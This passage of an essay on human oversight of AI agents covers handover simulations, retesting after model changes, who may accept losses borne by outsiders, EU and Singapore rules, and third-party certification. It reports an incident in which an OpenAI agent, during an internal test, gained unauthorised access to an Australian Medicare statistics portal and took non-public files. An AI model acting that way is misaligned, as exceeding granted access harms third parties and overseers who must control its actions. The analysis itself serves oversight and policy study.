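| Adaptive, with a memory of when incidents occurred | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Adaptive, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No handovers | −98.1 | −96.0 |

Switching therefore did not always help. When a person started in control, the policy without a memory of timing did worse than leaving that person in charge throughout.

The best amount of human control also depended heavily on the assumptions. When the simulation started with the AI in control, tripling the strength of clustering raised the person's share of the time in control from 0.9% to 73.6%. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut that share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Higher handover fees made the policy more likely to stay with whoever started in control. This suggests that frequent changes of authority have a downside whether authority is widened or narrowed, which a rule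 that always narrows it quickly doesn't account for.

The recorded sessions tested only whether incidents could be predicted. The claim that taking control would improve the outcome rests on the simulation, which assumes that human checking weakens the clusters and that the supervisor sees incidents immediately, whereas the shop's audits may find an error days later. Yan and colleagues also say that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside their system. For the manager, the most useful lesson is to record when errors happen as well as how many, and to wait for a cluster to pass before restoring the agent's authority.

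### Changes that should reopen the decision

The manager can see a problem in an error count only after the problem has started. She knows about some changes in advance, so she can decide before anything goes wrong which authority depends on them.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What the shop could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | All measured error rates | Keep the old model working while the new one runs in shadow mode |
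| New instructions | At least the decisions they could affect | Rerun the paired fixtures, then check a fresh sample of real cases |
| New or changed tool | Every action that uses it | Require approval for those actions until staff have checked enough of them |
| New case type, such as marketplace orders | Error rates for those cases | Send them to staff and leave the other refunds alone |
| Change in traffic, such as a courier strike | Error rates that assumed the usual mix | Lower the daily cap and audit more cases |

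Even a small change in instructions can matter. In the earlier tests, one sentence about when to pause could make an agent much safer or nearly useless. An agent that saves notes or learns new procedures can also change without anyone editing its instructions. Shajari argues that authority should not automatically carry over when such learning affects the evidence that justified granting it.

Retesting is manageable for refunds because the shop handles enough in a day to supply 198 cases, although it should spread them over several weeks. Deletions are harder to retest because, even if a reliable recovery period reduces the requirement to 300 error-free cases, collecting them takes about eight weeks. If the shop changed models every three months and began each test only after the switch, the agent could delete accounts without approval for only about five weeks in every thirteen. Running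 the new model in shadow mode before the switch avoids most of this gap, if the old model is still available.

The manager will not notice every relevant change. A model provider may update its service without changing the name, or a colleague may alter a form that supplies the agent with data. An expiry date offers some protection. If the agent's permission to pay refunds lapses after three months unless she renews it, that permission cannot continue indefinitely on evidence from before an unnoticed change. She should base the renewal on recent audited cases, because a total that includes thousands of good refunds from last year could hide a bad month.

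## When is a low error rate not enough?

The usual argument for letting an agent act alone has four steps:

1. The agent's error rate for this kind of action is known.
2. The costs of errors and of reviews have been counted.
3. The expected loss from errors is acceptable, because preventing them would cost more.
4. Therefore, the agent may act without approval.

Even if the support manager has established the first two steps beyond doubt, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the third step doesn't specify who finds the loss acceptable. For the conclusion to follow, someone must be entitled to accept the loss on behalf of the people who would bear it, and someone must answer for it afterwards.

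Money lost to mistaken refunds belongs to the shop's owners, who have put the manager in charge of it and can hold her responsible if she loses too much. Other actions put the loss on people who never gave her the right to risk it.

### Two mistakes that cost $50

Suppose the shop also sells gift vouchers, and the agent can cancel any that someone seems to have bought with a stolen card. The agent is wrong in 1% of cancellations and 1% of refunds, each mistake costs $50, and a review that catches every error costs $1. Under the cost rule, the agent should act alone in both cases.

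| | 1,000 refunds | 1,000 voucher cancellations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong actions | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from errors | $500 | $500 |
| Who bears it | The shop | Ten people who received vouchers as gifts |
| What the shop gains by dropping review | $500 | $1,500 |

In both cases, the shop saves $1,000 on reviews. Wrong refunds cost it $500, but wrong cancellations gain it $500, because it keeps money it owes to the recipients. The recipients may never have dealt with the shop before, and the manager has no right to give up their $50.

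The shop can bear the loss itself by reinstating the cancelled vouchers and paying customers for the inconvenience. But someone whose voucher fails at the checkout may assume it has expired and never complain. The shop would therefore have to tell every recipient about the cancellation, explain the reason, and have an employee consider any objection. Payment also can't undo some losses, such as when the agent deletes the only copies of photographs that a customer uploaded for printing.

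Public rules can justify imposing a risk without individual consent, which answers the objection that nobody could run a business if they needed consent from everyone they might harm. The courier who delivers the shop's headphones puts pedestrians at risk without asking them, but needs a licence and insurance, and has to obey speed limits set by a government that those pedestrians can vote out. Legislators have only begun to write such rules for AI agents.

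### An agent on an Australian government website

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent exposed people to a risk they had no part in accepting. OpenAI had asked it to research public medical spending in an internal test of its capabilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. When the agent could not get some of the information it was looking for, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

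Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the responsible agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

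Even 100 such incidents in a billion runs would be an error rate of only 1 in 10 million. Measuring errors per run probably makes the agent look safer than it is, but a better denominator would not make up for the missing consent. OpenAI stood to benefit from the test, while an Australian agency and the people whose information it holds bore some of the risk. They could do little to limit the damage until they knew about it.

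It was also unclear who could hold OpenAI accountable for the incident. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the access broke no current law, and police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Without an investigation, no court considered whether anyone had broken the law, so that question remains unsettled.

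OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that AI companies could decide whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November, the Australian government said it would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

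According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly are also expected to get some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because without it a company that searches billions of its own records for misconduct may be collecting evidence against itself, and if it stops searching, nobody will know the error rate.

### What two European laws require

The EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both require human involvement in some automated decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, those that employers use to select job applicants, and AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of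 their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 but do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

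Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

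If the shop had customers in the EU, wrongly cancelling a $50 voucher would probably not affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A public agency's agent that stopped someone's housing benefit would have a legal effect on that person. It would also be high-risk under the AI Act, even if its expected loss were no greater than that of the shop's agent.

Neither article sets an error rate at which human oversight may end. Such a threshold would not fit Article 22, because the right it grants applies to correct decisions as well as wrong ones. An agency that proved its agent was never wrong would still need to show that one of the exceptions applied.

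Having an employee approve everything without reading it doesn't solve the problem. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### Who signs for the agent

In January 2026, Singapore's government published voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access and to define when a person must approve its actions, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026).

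Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also covers agents supplied by another company, so a shop in Singapore could not escape responsibility for a wrong cancellation by blaming the vendor. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May update that added advice on third-party agents and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

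The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a written authorisation, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, for each use of an agent. A deployment owner is accountable for the agent's results in that workflow. An "accountable risk owner" approves the first grant of authority and every expansion, using evidence that the organisation specified beforehand. Changing the agent's tools, scope or setting can require a new approval.

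The profile also contains a register of actions with serious consequences, including those that affect outsiders. For each action, it records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check it must pass, who approves it, and where disputes go. The shop's entry for cancelling vouchers might record that a wrong cancellation harms the recipient, that staff can reinstate the voucher, and that the software must notify the recipient 24 hours before cancelling it. If the finance director is the risk owner, the manager needs the director's approval to drop the notice or raise the value limit.

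This makes it harder for authority to grow without anyone deciding to widen it. But the forum lets each organisation set its own acceptable error rate, and the approvals it describes come from people inside that organisation. In the voucher example, the finance director would be accepting a loss on behalf of strangers while her own department kept the money. The shop could give the head of customer complaints a veto, but she also works for the shop.

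### Asking an outsider to check

Even conscientious developers are badly placed to judge their own evidence, because they choose the test cases, decide which failures are artificial, and usually want the agent to pass. Anthropic's tests of its own classifier and Doctronic's review of its own prescription renewals both have this weakness.

Feng and colleagues propose that third parties, such as government institutes, non-profit organisations or companies, issue autonomy certificates for agents. The developer gives the third party private access to the agent and submits an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The third party runs its own private tests and either issues a certificate for that level or asks for changes. The certificate covers a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. If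 any of these changes, the developer has to renew it, though small changes could go through a faster review.

Private tests would stop the developer from tuning the agent to them or choosing which results to report. But if developers pay outside bodies for certificates and can choose who issues them, a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one.

A certificate would show the manager how much the agent involves its user, but not how often it makes mistakes or whether outsiders have agreed to bear the losses. An agent certified to seek approval before cancelling vouchers could still send every request to an employee who approves them all. Feng and colleagues recognise this difficulty in a different example, where they consider the risks similar whether an agent can earn money by itself or needs only a simple approval from its user.

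Testing an agent before release also would not have revealed what happened on the Medicare portal in June. OpenAI found the incident in its own records, so an outside reviewer would have needed access to those records as well as to the agent.

### When a signature protects nobody

The strongest reason to doubt the value of human approval is that it may protect outsiders less than an automatic check. Suppose the agent proposes the same ten wrong cancellations. About nine people would lose their vouchers if the shop's staff were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, but only about one would if an automatic check did as well as Anthropic's classifier did on the same commands. Requiring human approval for the recipients' sake would then leave them worse off than using the automatic check.

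The World Economic Forum accepts much of this. It warns that frequent approvals can become routine, that agents may act faster than people can review them, and that supervisors may lack the expertise to judge an agent's reasoning. It suggests rotating reviewers and regularly testing them on cases with known answers. It also allows fixed software rules to replace human approval, but it does not want critical limits to depend solely on another AI system.

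An employee's signature can also give false reassurance about accountability. If she has ten seconds to judge each cancellation and can't see the payment record, blaming her for a mistake doesn't help the recipient. The person who set her workload and gave the agent its authority had far more control over the outcome, so it makes more sense to hold that person accountable.

The shop can separate the two jobs. An automatic check can look for errors in every cancellation, while a named manager answers for the decision to rely on it and an employee hears objections from recipients. Article 22 allows a similar arrangement for decisions based on a contract or consent, since the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention but nobody has to approve each decision in advance.

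The automatic check must still work on the errors that harm outsiders, and Anthropic's classifier did far worse on ambiguous requests. A voucher bought with an unfamiliar card for a recipient in another country could be fraud or a birthday present. The shop would need to measure the check on cases like that and have someone other than the check's developer choose them.
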